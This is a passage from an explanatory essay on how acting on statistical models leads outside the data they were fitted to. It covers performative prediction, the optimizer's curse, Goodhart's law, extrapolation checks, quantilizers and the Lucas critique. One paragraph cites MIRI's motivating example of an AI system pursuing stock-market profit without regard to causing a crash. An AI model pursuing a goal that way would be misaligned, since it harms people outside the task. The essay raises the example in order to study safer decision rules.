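# When acting on a statistical model takes you outside the data it was fitted to

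## How using a model can take you outside its data

A statistical model is a rule for predicting one quantity from others. An analyst picks the general form of the rule, such as a straight line, and then fits, or estimates, the model by choosing the numbers in it that best match a set of past records. People usually fit models to act on them. For example, a bank predicts repayment to decide on loans, and a hotel predicts bookings to set its prices. But the records describe how things went before anyone acted on the model. Acting on it can create situations that the records do not contain, and the predictions may fail there.

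A laboratory case shows the problem at its simplest. In Penn State's *Extrapolation*, a lesson from an online statistics course, researchers counted colonies of bacteria on plates with different concentrations of urine, from 0 to 5.80 millilitres per plate. The line that best fitted their counts was

colonies = 16.07 + 1.616 × concentration

which rises from about 16 colonies at zero to about 25 at the highest concentration. At 11.60 millilitres, twice that maximum, the same line gives 34.8 colonies. The researchers then ran the experiment at 11.60 and counted about 15.1, fewer than the line gives for a plate with no urine at all.

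The *fitted range* of a model is the set of values, and combinations of values, that occurred in the data it was fitted to. *Extrapolation* is prediction for a case outside that range. The range of a single variable is easy to read off, as with the bacteria, but combinations are harder to check. A data set of adults may include people who weigh 50 kilograms and people who are 195 centimetres tall, but nobody who is both. The University of Texas at Austin's *Extrapolation Beyond the Range of the Data* illustrates this with data points that form a rough ellipse and a new case that lies clearly outside it. A plot is enough to show such a case when there are two variables, but with many variables the analyst has to calculate how far the case lies from the bulk of the data, and it is easy to extrapolate without noticing.

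Any forecast of next year has to extrapolate in time. The same page shows a curve fitted to men's best times in the 100 metres from 2001 to 2009. The trend from before 2006 would have predicted noticeably slower times for 2008 and 2009 than the sprinters ran, while the trend from 2008 to 2009 would imply astonishingly fast times by 2013.

A *decision rule* is the procedure that turns a model's predictions into actions, such as "lend if the predicted chance of repayment is at least 90%". *Refitting*, or retraining, means estimating the same kind of model again on newer data, with or without the old data. Before using a model, analysts commonly check its predictions against records they held back from fitting. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) states that most machine-learning methods assume that observations are independent and that inputs and outcomes have the same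 joint distribution in the new data as in the old. Records held back from the same period meet that condition almost automatically, so a model can pass the check and still fail once somebody acts on its predictions.

### Three ways a decision can invalidate a model

**The decision reaches a new region of an unchanged system.** Suppose the bank with the 90% rule lowers its threshold to 70%. It now lends to kinds of applicants it has never funded, and its predictions for them may be wrong even though the applicants themselves have not changed. The bacteria example is similar, because doubling the concentration took the researchers into a range they had not measured but did not change the biology. This is the least serious of the three situations, because data from the new region correct the model's mistakes and those corrections remain valid.

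**The decision changes behaviour, which changes the relation the model describes.** If a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk, the extra cost makes them more likely to default. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and another in which applicants open several credit lines to improve their scores. This doesn't make them more able to repay, so the score becomes a worse predictor of repayment.

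When using a model changes the data it is meant to predict, this is called *performative prediction* (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). The change can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, contrast video recommendations, where a prominent position makes a visitor more likely to click, with traffic forecasts, where many drivers take the road that is predicted to be empty. *You Can Break A Predictive Model By Using It* mentions an index that landlords must follow when they raise rents, which can improve accuracy because new rents conform to the predictions. The same article describes a company that predicts which customers will leave and makes them a better offer. If the offer works and they stay, the prediction looks wrong.

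Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast sets off activity that alters the outcome, and concluded that theory and statistics alone could not forecast an economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Their argument, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, requires the outcome to stay within fixed limits and respond to the forecast without sudden jumps. If we plot the forecast along the bottom of a square and the resulting outcome up the side, we get an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the forecast equals the outcome. This proves that such a forecast exists, but finding it still takes some knowledge of how people respond.

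New data help less here than they did with the bacteria, because they describe how people behaved under the latest decision rule, and the next rule may change their behaviour again.

**The decision changes which outcomes get recorded.** A bank observes repayment only from people who received a loan, an employer learns about the skills of only the candidates it hired, and police register crime mostly where they patrol. Pagan and colleagues group these cases together for this reason. The effect doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. If the bank wrongly turns down a whole class of reliable borrowers, its later records will contain no repayments from them to contradict the model. Refitting on those records alone can leave the bank with a narrower fitted range than before.

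People can also drop out on their own. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform with 1,000 users recommended an item, and anyone who did not receive the recommendation left. A newcomer replaced each user who left, and the larger a group's share of the platform, the more likely the newcomer was to come from it. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. This is a toy model with a harsh rule for leaving, so the numbers do not carry over to real platforms, but it shows how a data set can come to represent mostly the people the model already serves well.

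These effects can occur together, and in lending they plausibly do. A bank that changes its approval threshold may attract applicants unlike those in its data, prompt others to raise their scores, and stop seeing outcomes for the people it now rejects. If its prediction errors then rose, the bank would struggle to tell from that alone which effect was responsible.

### Observing a value and setting it

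A model can also mislead at values well inside its fitted range. In *Use and Abuse of Regression* (1966), the statistician George Box distinguished two purposes of regression (fitting lines and similar formulas to data) that people confuse. One is predicting an outcome *y* from passive observation of *x*, and the other is discovering how deliberate changes in *x* would affect *y*. Passive prediction works as long as nobody interferes with the system that produced the data, but deliberately changing *x* interferes with that system.

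In Box's example of a chemical process, an impurity causes froth and lowers the yield, and operators raise the pressure whenever they see froth. High pressure and low yield will then occur together in the factory's records even if pressure has no effect on yield. In that case, a manager can still predict a poor batch from a high pressure reading, but lowering the pressure will produce more froth and leave the yield unchanged.

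Similarly, suppose a hotel charges €80 on quiet nights and sells 20 rooms, and charges €120 on busy nights and sells 45. Anyone who learns that tonight's price is €120 should expect about 45 bookings, but this doesn't mean the manager can fill the hotel on a quiet night by charging €120. That price is within the fitted range, but the hotel has never charged it on a quiet night. If the data include only prices and sales, not how busy each night was, checking the range won't reveal that this combination is missing.

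Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, studied a real case of this problem using about 60,000 bookings at nine European hotels over about 14 months. Managers followed automated price recommendations closely, but with a delay. When demand changed, the recommendation changed first and the actual price changed later. Bookings in between reflected the new demand at the old price, and later bookings reflected the new demand at the new price, so the difference between them could be attributed to price. This simple comparison was noisy and gave consistent estimates only for all the hotels together. A more elaborate method, which used the same delays and controlled for many other variables, produced usable estimates for single room types and showed, as expected, that higher prices reduced sales. The approach depends on the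 assumption that the recommendation system had all the information about demand that the manager had.

*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a householder who measures the outdoor temperature every morning and adjusts the heating or cooling to keep the house at a constant temperature. If the adjustment is right on average, the records show no relation between indoor and outdoor temperature. Someone who sees only those two measurements might conclude that the weather does not affect the house and switch the system off. An analyst who also has the control settings can recover the true effects if the control is imperfect, because the householder's small mistakes supply the needed variation, much as the managers' delays did in the hotels. Analysts can learn much less when a decision maker follows a rule exactly.

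A good causal model may predict poorly. Athey notes that a model built to predict sales may explain much of their variation, while one built to isolate the effect of price may explain very little, because it uses only the part of the price movements that is unrelated to demand. A decision about price still requires the causal model, because it estimates how changing the price would affect sales.

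### A worked example: getting to work on time

Consider a commuter who has always started getting ready 45 minutes before work. Getting ready and travelling takes 45 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, the risk of lateness depends on how many standard deviations of slack the commuter allows:

- Starting 45 minutes ahead means being late half the time, or about ten working days a month.
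- Starting 55 minutes ahead cuts this to 16%, about three days a month.
- Starting 65 minutes ahead cuts it to 2.3%, about one day every other month.

The commuter decides that 2.3% is acceptable and adopts the decision rule of starting two standard deviations earlier than the average requires. For now, that means 65 minutes.

The bell curve is only an approximation, because a breakdown can add far more time than a clear road can save, and missing a train by one minute may mean arriving 20 minutes late. The plan also assumes that the commuter will still need 45 minutes when 65 are available, but people who know they have plenty of time may well dawdle. This second problem would remain even if the curve were perfect.

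Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that each extra minute allowed adds half a minute to the average and that the standard deviation stays at 10 minutes. Starting 65 minutes ahead then raises the average from 45 to 55 minutes. That leaves only one standard deviation of slack, so the commuter is late on 16% of mornings instead of 2.3%.

The natural response is to refit. The commuter takes the new average of 55, adds 20 and starts 75 minutes ahead, which slows the routine further. If the commuter refits on the newest data each time, the sequence runs as follows:

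| | Average in the model (min) | Start ahead (min) | Average that results (min) | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 45 | 65 | 55 | 16% |
| First refit | 55 | 75 | 60 | 7% |
| Second refit | 60 | 80 | 62.5 | 4% |
| Third refit | 62.5 | 82.5 | 63.75 | 3% |
| Where it settles | 65 | 85 | 65 | 2.3% |

At 85 minutes the model is accurate again. It is now a *stable model*, meaning that refitting it on the data its own use produces does not change it. But the commuter gets up 20 minutes earlier than the first plan required.

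How far the start moves depends on how strongly the average responds to the allowance. If each extra minute allowed adds a fraction *b* of a minute to the average, the allowance settles at 20/(1 − *b*) minutes above the original 45. That is about 22 minutes when *b* is 0.1, 40 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.8. When *b* reaches 1, the allowance never settles, because the average rises as fast as the allowance does. The commuter is then late half the time whatever the plan, and every refit adds another 20 minutes.

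A stable model is not necessarily an *optimal model*, the one with the lowest error, or the best result, on the data that its own use produces. The commuter chose the 2.3% target when it seemed to require an extra 20 minutes a day. It actually requires 40, and being late three mornings a month might be better than that. The model can also be wrong about other plans even though it is accurate at 85 minutes. With its fixed average of 65, it predicts that someone who starts 65 minutes ahead will be late half the time, when the true figure is 16%. This is a *misspecified model*, meaning that no choice of numbers can make it match the real process, because it leaves out the effect of the allowance. The commuter won't discover the error while always starting 85 minutes ahead. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which a wrong model matches everything observed because nobody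 takes the actions that would show it to be wrong.

Whether people slow down this much is uncertain. Parkinson's law is the idea that work expands to fill the available time. Time magazine reported an early test by the psychologist Elliot Aronson, who gave some students five minutes to prepare a talk and others 15, then gave both groups a similar task with no limit. The five-minute group spent about five minutes on the second task. *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law* (1999) argued that nobody had yet demonstrated the law in individuals without an experimental artefact. In its own studies, students expected to judge four sets of photographs, and those told before the third set that the fourth was cancelled spent longer on the third than a comparison group did. Two exact repetitions gave the same result. But Chicago Booth's *This Deadline Related Mistake May Be Costing You Money*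 describes an experiment with online jigsaw puzzles in which people with longer deadlines took only slightly more time. A value of *b* well below one half seems quite possible for tasks like that.

When people know a clock has been changed, though, they may adjust for nearly all of the change. *Experiments with a random clock* dismisses the trick of setting a watch ten minutes fast, since anyone who knows about the ten minutes allows for them. A random shift of between zero and ten minutes, unknown to the wearer, worked better for the paper's chronically late author, whose median lateness fell from nine minutes to one. The trial covered only one person over a short period, and the author admits to perhaps having been more careful than usual because they wanted it to succeed.

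There are broadly four views on what a decision maker should do, and the commuter could try any of them. One is to stay close to the data, by starting perhaps 50 minutes ahead and going no further, which makes sense if decisions similar to past ones capture most of the benefit. Another is to rely on *structural relations*, those that stay the same when the decision rule changes. Here that would be the link between the time allowed and the time taken, but it is hard to know which relations are that stable. A third is to keep refitting on new data, as in the table, though the process may not settle, or may settle on a poor result. The last is to vary decisions in order to learn. Under the assumptions above, a few weeks at 45 minutes and a few at 65 would reveal the half-minute response and let the commuter go straight to 85, but would mean being late some mornings. The harm from such experiments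 matters more when the decisions concern loans or medical care and somebody else bears it.

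## First view: stay close to the data

The first view is that a decision maker should stick to actions similar to those in the records, and should want much stronger evidence before going further. The main argument for it is that picking the action with the best predicted result favours actions the model overrates as well as good ones. Any fitted model makes errors, and these are usually largest where data are sparse, so the most overrated actions tend to lie outside the fitted range.

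### How the error grows with distance

When an analyst fits a straight line to *n* records and uses it to predict a new outcome at the value *x*₀, the variance of the prediction error is

σ²(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here σ² is the variance of individual outcomes around the true line, x̄ is the average of the recorded *x* values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error of the prediction. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains that the error has two sources, the scatter of individual outcomes and the uncertainty about their average. The second source has two parts of its own, so the formula has three terms:

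- The 1 stands for the scatter of individual outcomes. More data won't reduce it.
- The 1/*n* stands for uncertainty about the height of the line in the middle of the data.
- The last term stands for uncertainty about the slope. A wrong slope does no harm at x̄, but the resulting error grows in proportion to the distance from it. Records that are more spread out, and so have a larger Sxx, fix the slope more precisely.

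Suppose a bakery has ten days of sales records for one kind of cake. It charged €9 on two days, €10 on six and €11 on two, so the average price is €10 and the sum of squared deviations from it, Sxx, is 4. The fitted line for the number of cakes sold per day is *q* = 60 − 2*p*, where *p* is the price in euros, and daily sales scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 2 cakes. Predicted daily revenue is *p*(60 − 2*p*), which is highest at a price of €15, although the bakery has never charged more than €11. The predicted revenue is €450 a day at €15, compared with €400 at €10.

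At €10, the variance of predicted demand is 4 × (1 + 0.1 + 0) = 4.4, so the standard error is 2.1 cakes. At €15, the variance is 4 × (1 + 0.1 + 25/4) = 29.4 and the standard error is 5.4 cakes. The whole increase comes from uncertainty in the slope, which has a standard error of 1. The true slope could easily be −3 instead of −2. If it is, and the line is right about sales at €10, the bakery would sell 25 cakes at €15 and take in €375, less than it does now.

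A cautious bakery could assume that sales at each price will be two standard errors below the prediction, and choose the price with the highest revenue on that assumption:

| Price | Predicted sales | Standard error | Predicted revenue | Revenue if sales are two standard errors lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €9 | 42 | 2.3 | €378 | €336 |
| €10 | 40 | 2.1 | €400 | €358 |
| €11 | 38 | 2.3 | €418 | €367 |
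| €12 | 36 | 2.9 | €432 | €362 |
| €13 | 34 | 3.7 | €442 | €347 |
| €15 | 30 | 5.4 | €450 | €287 |

The best price under this rule is about €11.15, barely above the highest price in the records. If the bakery plans to keep the new price for months, the daily scatter averages out, so the bakery can drop the 1 from the formula. The best price is then about €10.70.

The formula covers only chance error, and it assumes that the true relation is a straight line. Penn State's conditions for using the formula include both a straight-line relation and a new value within the scope of the model. So the standard error of 5.4 cakes at €15 is itself an extrapolation, and probably too small.

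*When Should You Trust Your Predictions?*, a textbook chapter on modelling, shows how far such error estimates can mislead. It fits a linear model to daily passenger numbers at a Chicago train station from 2001 to August 2016. The model's typical error was about 870 passengers in a two-week test in 2016, and about 17,200 over two weeks in June 2020, during the pandemic. Its 95% prediction intervals were about as wide in 2020 as in 2016. For 1 June 2020 the interval ran from 15,900 to 24,300 passengers, but the recorded number was two.

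### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is right on average, because an option can rank highest through real merit or through a lucky error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out their examples. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the average excess is 1.54 standard deviations.

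The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. So the overestimate for the chosen option is at least as large as the error in the estimate for the truly best one. Because that error averages zero, the overestimate averages at least zero.

The effect shrinks when the options truly differ. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the best one gets the highest estimate 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler originally published a figure of 0.22 for this case and corrected it in 2007 after finding a mistake in their simulation. Errors that the options share also reduce the effect. The bakery's predictions all come from one line, so the figure of 1.54 would not apply to ten prices along it.

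*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had worked on the same problem independently, stresses that the estimate is overoptimistic but the decision may still be sound. That is right if all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, because the option with the highest estimate is then still the best choice. But estimates for actions outside the fitted range are usually less reliable than those inside it, and this changes which option gets chosen. Suppose ten options are equally good, nine have estimates with a standard error of 1, and the tenth is far from the data and has a standard error of 5. The tenth will have the highest estimate about 38% of the time instead of 10%, and when it does, its estimate will be too high by nearly 5 on average.

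Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior judgement about how good such options usually are, giving less weight to less reliable estimates. Suppose the options' true values vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate with a standard error of 1 should then move halfway to that average, and one with a standard error of 5 should move 25/26 of the way. An unfamiliar option with a standard error of 5 that appears to be 5 better than average is only about 0.2 better after the correction. A familiar option with a standard error of 1 that appears to be 1 better than average is 0.5 better after the correction, so it is the better choice.

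*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that, if the prior judgement is accurate, this correction removes the average disappointment and leads to decisions that are at least as good on average. If the prior allows for more variation than there is, some of the bias remains. Ben-Haim objects that it may be unclear where the necessary probabilities should come from. This is a real difficulty outside the fitted range, where the decision maker has little experience of how such actions turn out.

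### Goodhart's law at the extremes

Besides the danger of random error, the relation itself may be different in the new region. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, that a pattern in data tends to break down when people start relying on it to control something. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* more loosely, saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the bakery, the measure is predicted revenue and the goal is actual revenue.

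*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. One is selecting for random error, as in the optimizer's curse. In another, the *extremal* form, selecting for very high values of the measure leads to a region where the measure and the goal are no longer related as they were in the data. The paper divides this form into two cases.

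In one case the model is inadequate. The true relation is the same everywhere, but the analyst has used a simplified version that works only near the data. Suppose the bakery's true demand is 60 − 2*p* − 0.5(*p* − 10)². At €9 and €11 this curve is only half a cake below the straight line, too small a gap to detect in ten days of sales with a scatter of 2 cakes. At €15 it is 12.5 cakes below the line, so the bakery would sell 17.5 cakes and take about €263, which is worse than even the cautious figure in the table. At the cautious price of €11.15, sales would be less than one cake a day below the line, and the bakery would still take more than it did at €10.

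The other case is a change of regime, where the process works differently beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. For the bakery, the boundary might be €13, the price of a similar cake at the café next door. Demand could follow the line exactly up to that price and then fall almost to nothing.

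More data help only when the problem is an inadequate model. With thousands of sales records at prices from €9 to €11, the bakery could detect the slight curve and fit a better formula. But no number of records in that range would reveal the drop at €13. The bakery could learn about it only by trying a higher price or from information outside its sales data, such as what the café charges. *Embedded Agency* similarly describes the extremal form in general as harder to anticipate than random error, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

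How much harm this does depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which version holds depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are rare enough, further optimisation tends to be merely useless. If the distribution has long tails, so that huge gaps occasionally occur, optimisation can make the real outcome worse. This supports caution outside the fitted range, where the data don't limit how wrong a prediction can be.

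### Checking several variables at once

To stay close to the data, a decision maker has to spot new combinations of familiar values, like the hotel's €120 price on a quiet night.

Suppose the hotel had recorded how busy each night was, and that price and busyness had a correlation of 0.9. A price one standard deviation above average is routine on a night that is one standard deviation busier than average. On a night one standard deviation quieter than average, the price and the level of busyness are each as common as before, but the hotel has hardly ever had them together. In the two-variable version of the variance formula, the term for distance from the data is 19 times as large for the quiet night as for the busy one.

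One way to find such cases is to draw a boundary around the data. *Assessing cetacean surveys throughout the Mediterranean Sea* uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. For two variables, it is a polygon with its corners at the outermost points. The definition works for any number of variables, but the computation becomes difficult beyond about ten. Because a convex hull has no gaps, it also includes any empty areas in the middle of the data, where the model hasn't been tested.

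Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data*, use a test based on prediction variance instead. They extend the *independent variable hull*, a boundary that R. Dennis Cook proposed for linear regression in 1979, to more complicated models. An analyst calculates the variance of the average predicted outcome at every observed point and notes the largest. A new case lies outside the hull if its own variance is larger than that, and inside otherwise.

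For the bakery, this test gives the same answer as checking the lowest and highest prices. Leaving out the daily scatter, the largest variance in the data is 0.35σ², at €9 and €11, while the variance at €15 is 6.35σ². In other models, a point can fail the test even though it lies inside the convex hull. For example, if an analyst fits a curve to data with a wide gap in the middle, some points in the gap can fail.

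Conn and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated landscapes, each a grid of 900 cells with a known number of animals. They surveyed 45 cells per landscape and predicted the total, giving each model two of the three habitat variables that determined where the animals lived. When the surveyed cells clustered around a base in the middle, two of the three model types overestimated the total by about 30% on average. When the researchers counted only the cells inside the hull, the average error was close to zero, with a slight tendency to underestimate. They considered this better for conservation, because managers who overestimate a population may allow too much hunting.

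They also applied the test to an aerial survey of ribbon seals in the Bering Sea. Two of three models predicted implausibly large numbers of seals along the southern edge of the study area, mostly in cells outside the hull. Many of these cells were open water, where the survey could not have found any seals because it counted seals on ice. The test showed where the problem was, but the researchers needed knowledge about seals to fix it. They added the assumption that cells with almost no ice had no seals, and fitted the models again. The three estimates for the whole area then ranged from about 64,000 to 92,000, while those for the cells inside the hull in all three models ranged only from about 53,000 to 59,000.

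Conn and colleagues note that in models of counts the hull tends to catch only predictions that are too high, because the variance rises with the prediction. The hull also takes the variance from the fitted model, which may be wrong. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* instead measures how far the inputs for a new day are from the centre of the old inputs, without using the model's predictions. This distance was below 3.7 for half of the days in the Chicago data. It was about 9.3 for most of the June 2020 days that the chapter lists, greater than for 99.7% of the earlier days. This check would have caught the predictions that the intervals missed.

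People often don't run this kind of check. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) examined models for several social applications and found that they extrapolated frequently and without any notice. It raises the question, for example, of whether to trust a recommended medical procedure when the patient is older than everyone in the data.

### Rules that keep decisions near the data

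The strictest rule excludes any action outside the hull. A *lower-bound rule* is more flexible. It subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each prediction, as the bakery did, so an unfamiliar action can still be chosen if its predicted advantage is large enough.

Ben-Haim starts from the lowest result the decision maker can accept. The robustness of an option is the number of standard errors by which its result can fall short of the prediction before it drops below that minimum, and the decision maker picks the most robust option. If the bakery needs at least €350 a day, the most robust price is about €10.85, which can withstand a shortfall of 2.7 standard errors. But if it needs €430 to stay open, the model predicts that every price up to €11 will bring in too little. The most robust price is then about €14, though it can withstand a shortfall of only 0.3 standard errors. So the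 same wish for safety can be a reason to leave the fitted range when every familiar option is unacceptable.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does not require a standard error. She was concerned with AI systems whose instructions leave out something important. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people have done in the past. It ranks these actions by predicted result, keeps the top fraction *q*, and chooses among them at random, in proportion to how common they were. If the bakery sets *q* to one half, it keeps the two days at €11 and three of the six days at €10. It therefore has a 40% chance of charging €11 and a 60%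 chance of charging €10, and never charges €15.

The quantilizer limits the average harm from effects that the model leaves out. For example, some customers may resent a high price and never come back, which doesn't show up in the day's revenue. The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in past practice, so the average hidden harm can be at most 1/*q* times what it was, or double when *q* is one half. *When to use quantilization*, restating Taylor's proofs, explains that the quantilizer also has the highest predicted result of all the rules that keep to this limit on probabilities.

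The same article describes when the rule is a poor choice. Taylor's guarantee suits situations where an action may turn out much worse than predicted but not much better. If hidden effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of past practice comes with a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known and tolerable limit, taking the action with the best predicted outcome may be better. If the best ordinary actions are barely better than average, there is little reason to depart from past practice.

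Many decisions come in sequences, where each action affects what is possible later. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods by which a program learns from rewards what to do in each situation. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try actions itself. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action available next. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that every update therefore uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which makes it subject to the optimizer's curse. A variant called Double Q-learning reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates from different data, using one to choose the best next action and the other to value it.

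A program that can act will eventually try an overrated action and discover the mistake. An offline program, which learns only from existing records, can't test its estimates this way, so the error remains and spreads to the estimates for all the actions that lead up to the overrated one. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated robots. Two programs used the same learning method and learned from the same records, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other performed much worse. The paper's solution was to limit the offline program to actions similar to those recorded in similar situations. Some later methods allow any action but lower the estimated values of actions missing from the records.

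These restrictions have not solved the problem for long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park et al., 2025) tested offline methods on difficult simulated tasks with up to 1,000 times the usual data, and many still levelled off far below the best possible performance. Park and colleagues attributed this mainly to the length of the tasks. Methods that shortened the sequence of steps the program had to handle did substantially better.

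### What caution costs and what it misses

If the bakery's line is correct, charging €11.15 brings in about €420 a day, compared with €450 at €15. The case for giving up that €30 is less obvious than it looks from the table. If demand is a straight line and the bakery knows nothing beyond its ten records, the slope is as likely to be flatter than the estimate as steeper, and €15 brings in the most revenue on average. The bakery might still prefer €11.15 because a loss would hurt more than an equal gain would help, or because it knows from other products that customers react strongly to price. The most convincing reason is doubt that the line continues as far as €15. But the standard error doesn't measure that doubt, so the choice of two standard errors, rather than one or four, is largely arbitrary.

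Staying close to past practice also makes sense only if past practice was reasonably good. A quantilizer that starts from bad habits will choose the better ones among them. And cautious decisions produce new records much like the old ones, so the bakery learns almost nothing about the prices it has avoided.

A different problem arises when a small step changes how other people behave. Suppose the bakery charged €9 on two scattered days and now announces €9 as its permanent price. The café next door might not have reacted to two cheap days, but it may well respond to a permanent cut by lowering its own price, and the bakery will then sell fewer than the 42 cakes it expected. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a physical counterpart, in which someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but building many in one area slows the wind enough to invalidate the model. Every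 site may have had wind speeds well within the fitted range, just as the bakery has charged €9 before. Both plans would pass a range check, which compares the new values with the old ones but does not test whether their relation to the outcome will stay the same.

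## Second view: rely on relations that the decision does not change

People who hold the second view think a relation between an action and its outcome is safe to use for decisions, even somewhat outside the fitted range, as long as the action does not change that relation. If the action does change it, they consider the relation unsafe to use even in the middle of the data.

### Autonomy

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch discussed this property in a 1938 memorandum, calling it *autonomy*. *Haavelmo's Probability Approach and the Cointegrated VAR* (Juselius, 2012) notes that economists now more often call it structural invariance. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Frisch's former assistant Haavelmo explained it with a car. Someone who tests the car on a flat, dry road can work out an accurate formula linking the pressure on the throttle to the top speed. A driver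 may need only this formula to keep to a chosen speed. But the formula has very little autonomy, because it doesn't explain how the car works and can fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a great deal of autonomy, because each still describes its part of the mechanism when other parts change.

Haavelmo defines a relation's autonomy by considering all the structures that the economy might plausibly have. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of them. A relation derived by combining several others can't be more autonomous than any of them, and it is usually less so. The throttle formula combines facts about the engine, the tyres and the road, so a change in any of these can make it wrong.

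A relation can hold throughout the records and still have little autonomy, if the conditions it depends on happened not to change. Haavelmo therefore distinguished the influence a factor could have from the influence it had in a particular set of data. In tests on flat roads, for example, the slope of the road has no influence on the car's speed. An analyst who drops slope from the formula loses no accuracy until the car climbs a hill. Haavelmo thought economists often made this mistake when simple formulas fitted their data unexpectedly well, dropping the parts of their theories that could have explained a later failure.

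Autonomy is a matter of degree, since any relation may depend on a more basic one. No statistical procedure identifies the autonomous relations, and Haavelmo called finding them "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art".

According to Hoover's *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* (2012), most economists neglected this discussion, but Jacob Marschak took it up in 1953. Marschak added that a decision maker doesn't need a complete account of how everything works, only the relations, or combinations of relations, that are relevant to the decision and that the decision does not change.

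Suppose the bakery makes a profit of €160 a day by selling 40 cakes at €10. As long as conditions stay the same, its records of price and profit are enough to choose among the prices it has tried. Then the government starts charging the bakery a tax of €1 per cake. The old relation between price and profit no longer holds, but the bakery can correct it by subtracting €1 for every cake sold, which leaves €120 at a price of €10. To do this, it needs to know how many cakes it sells at each price, but not what it spends on flour or why people like cake. If the tax also leads the café to raise its prices, the bakery's sales at each price will change, and it will need to know something about the café's customers too.

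### The Lucas critique

The best-known version of the argument dates from 1976, when the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, applied it to the large statistical models that economists used to advise governments. These models had the general form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is the state of the economy in period *t*, including incomes and prices; *x*ₜ stands for policy variables such as tax rates; and εₜ stands for random shocks. Analysts estimate the parameters θ from past data. To compare policies, they would keep θ fixed, put in different values of *x* and see which gave the best results.

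Lucas objected that θ describes how people behave, for example how much they spend or invest. Their behaviour depends on what they expect, and what they expect depends partly on how the government usually acts. Lucas therefore described policy as a rule:

*x*ₜ = *G*(*y*ₜ, λ, ηₜ)

The parameters λ define the government's decision rule, such as how far it cuts taxes in a recession, and ηₜ stands for unsystematic departures from the rule. The rest of the economy then follows

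*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

A new rule changes the policy variables and, as people adapt, changes θ. An analyst who estimated θ under the old rule will predict only the first effect. To predict both, the analyst needs the function θ(λ), which describes how behaviour varies with the rule.

**Spending and income.** Lucas's easiest example uses Milton Friedman's theory that households base their spending on *permanent income*, roughly the level they expect to sustain in the long run. Income in any one year is permanent income plus a passing component, such as a bonus or the loss of a few weeks' pay. If an analyst fits a line to records of income and spending, its slope will be

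*k* × Var(permanent) / [Var(permanent) + Var(passing)]

where Var means variance and *k* is the fraction of permanent income that households spend. To keep the numbers simple, let *k* be 1 and let permanent income account for 30% of the variance. The slope is then 0.3. A household that receives €1,000 more than average this year can typically count on only €300 of it in later years, so it spends about €300 more. The line predicts spending well as long as incomes keep varying in the same way.

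Now the government promises every household an extra €1,000 a year permanently. The fitted line predicts that each will spend another €300 a year, but households know that the whole increase will last, so they spend about €1,000 more. For a single payment of €1,000, the line again predicts €300, which is now too high. A household that discounts the future by 5% a year and spreads the money accordingly would spend only about €50 in the first year.

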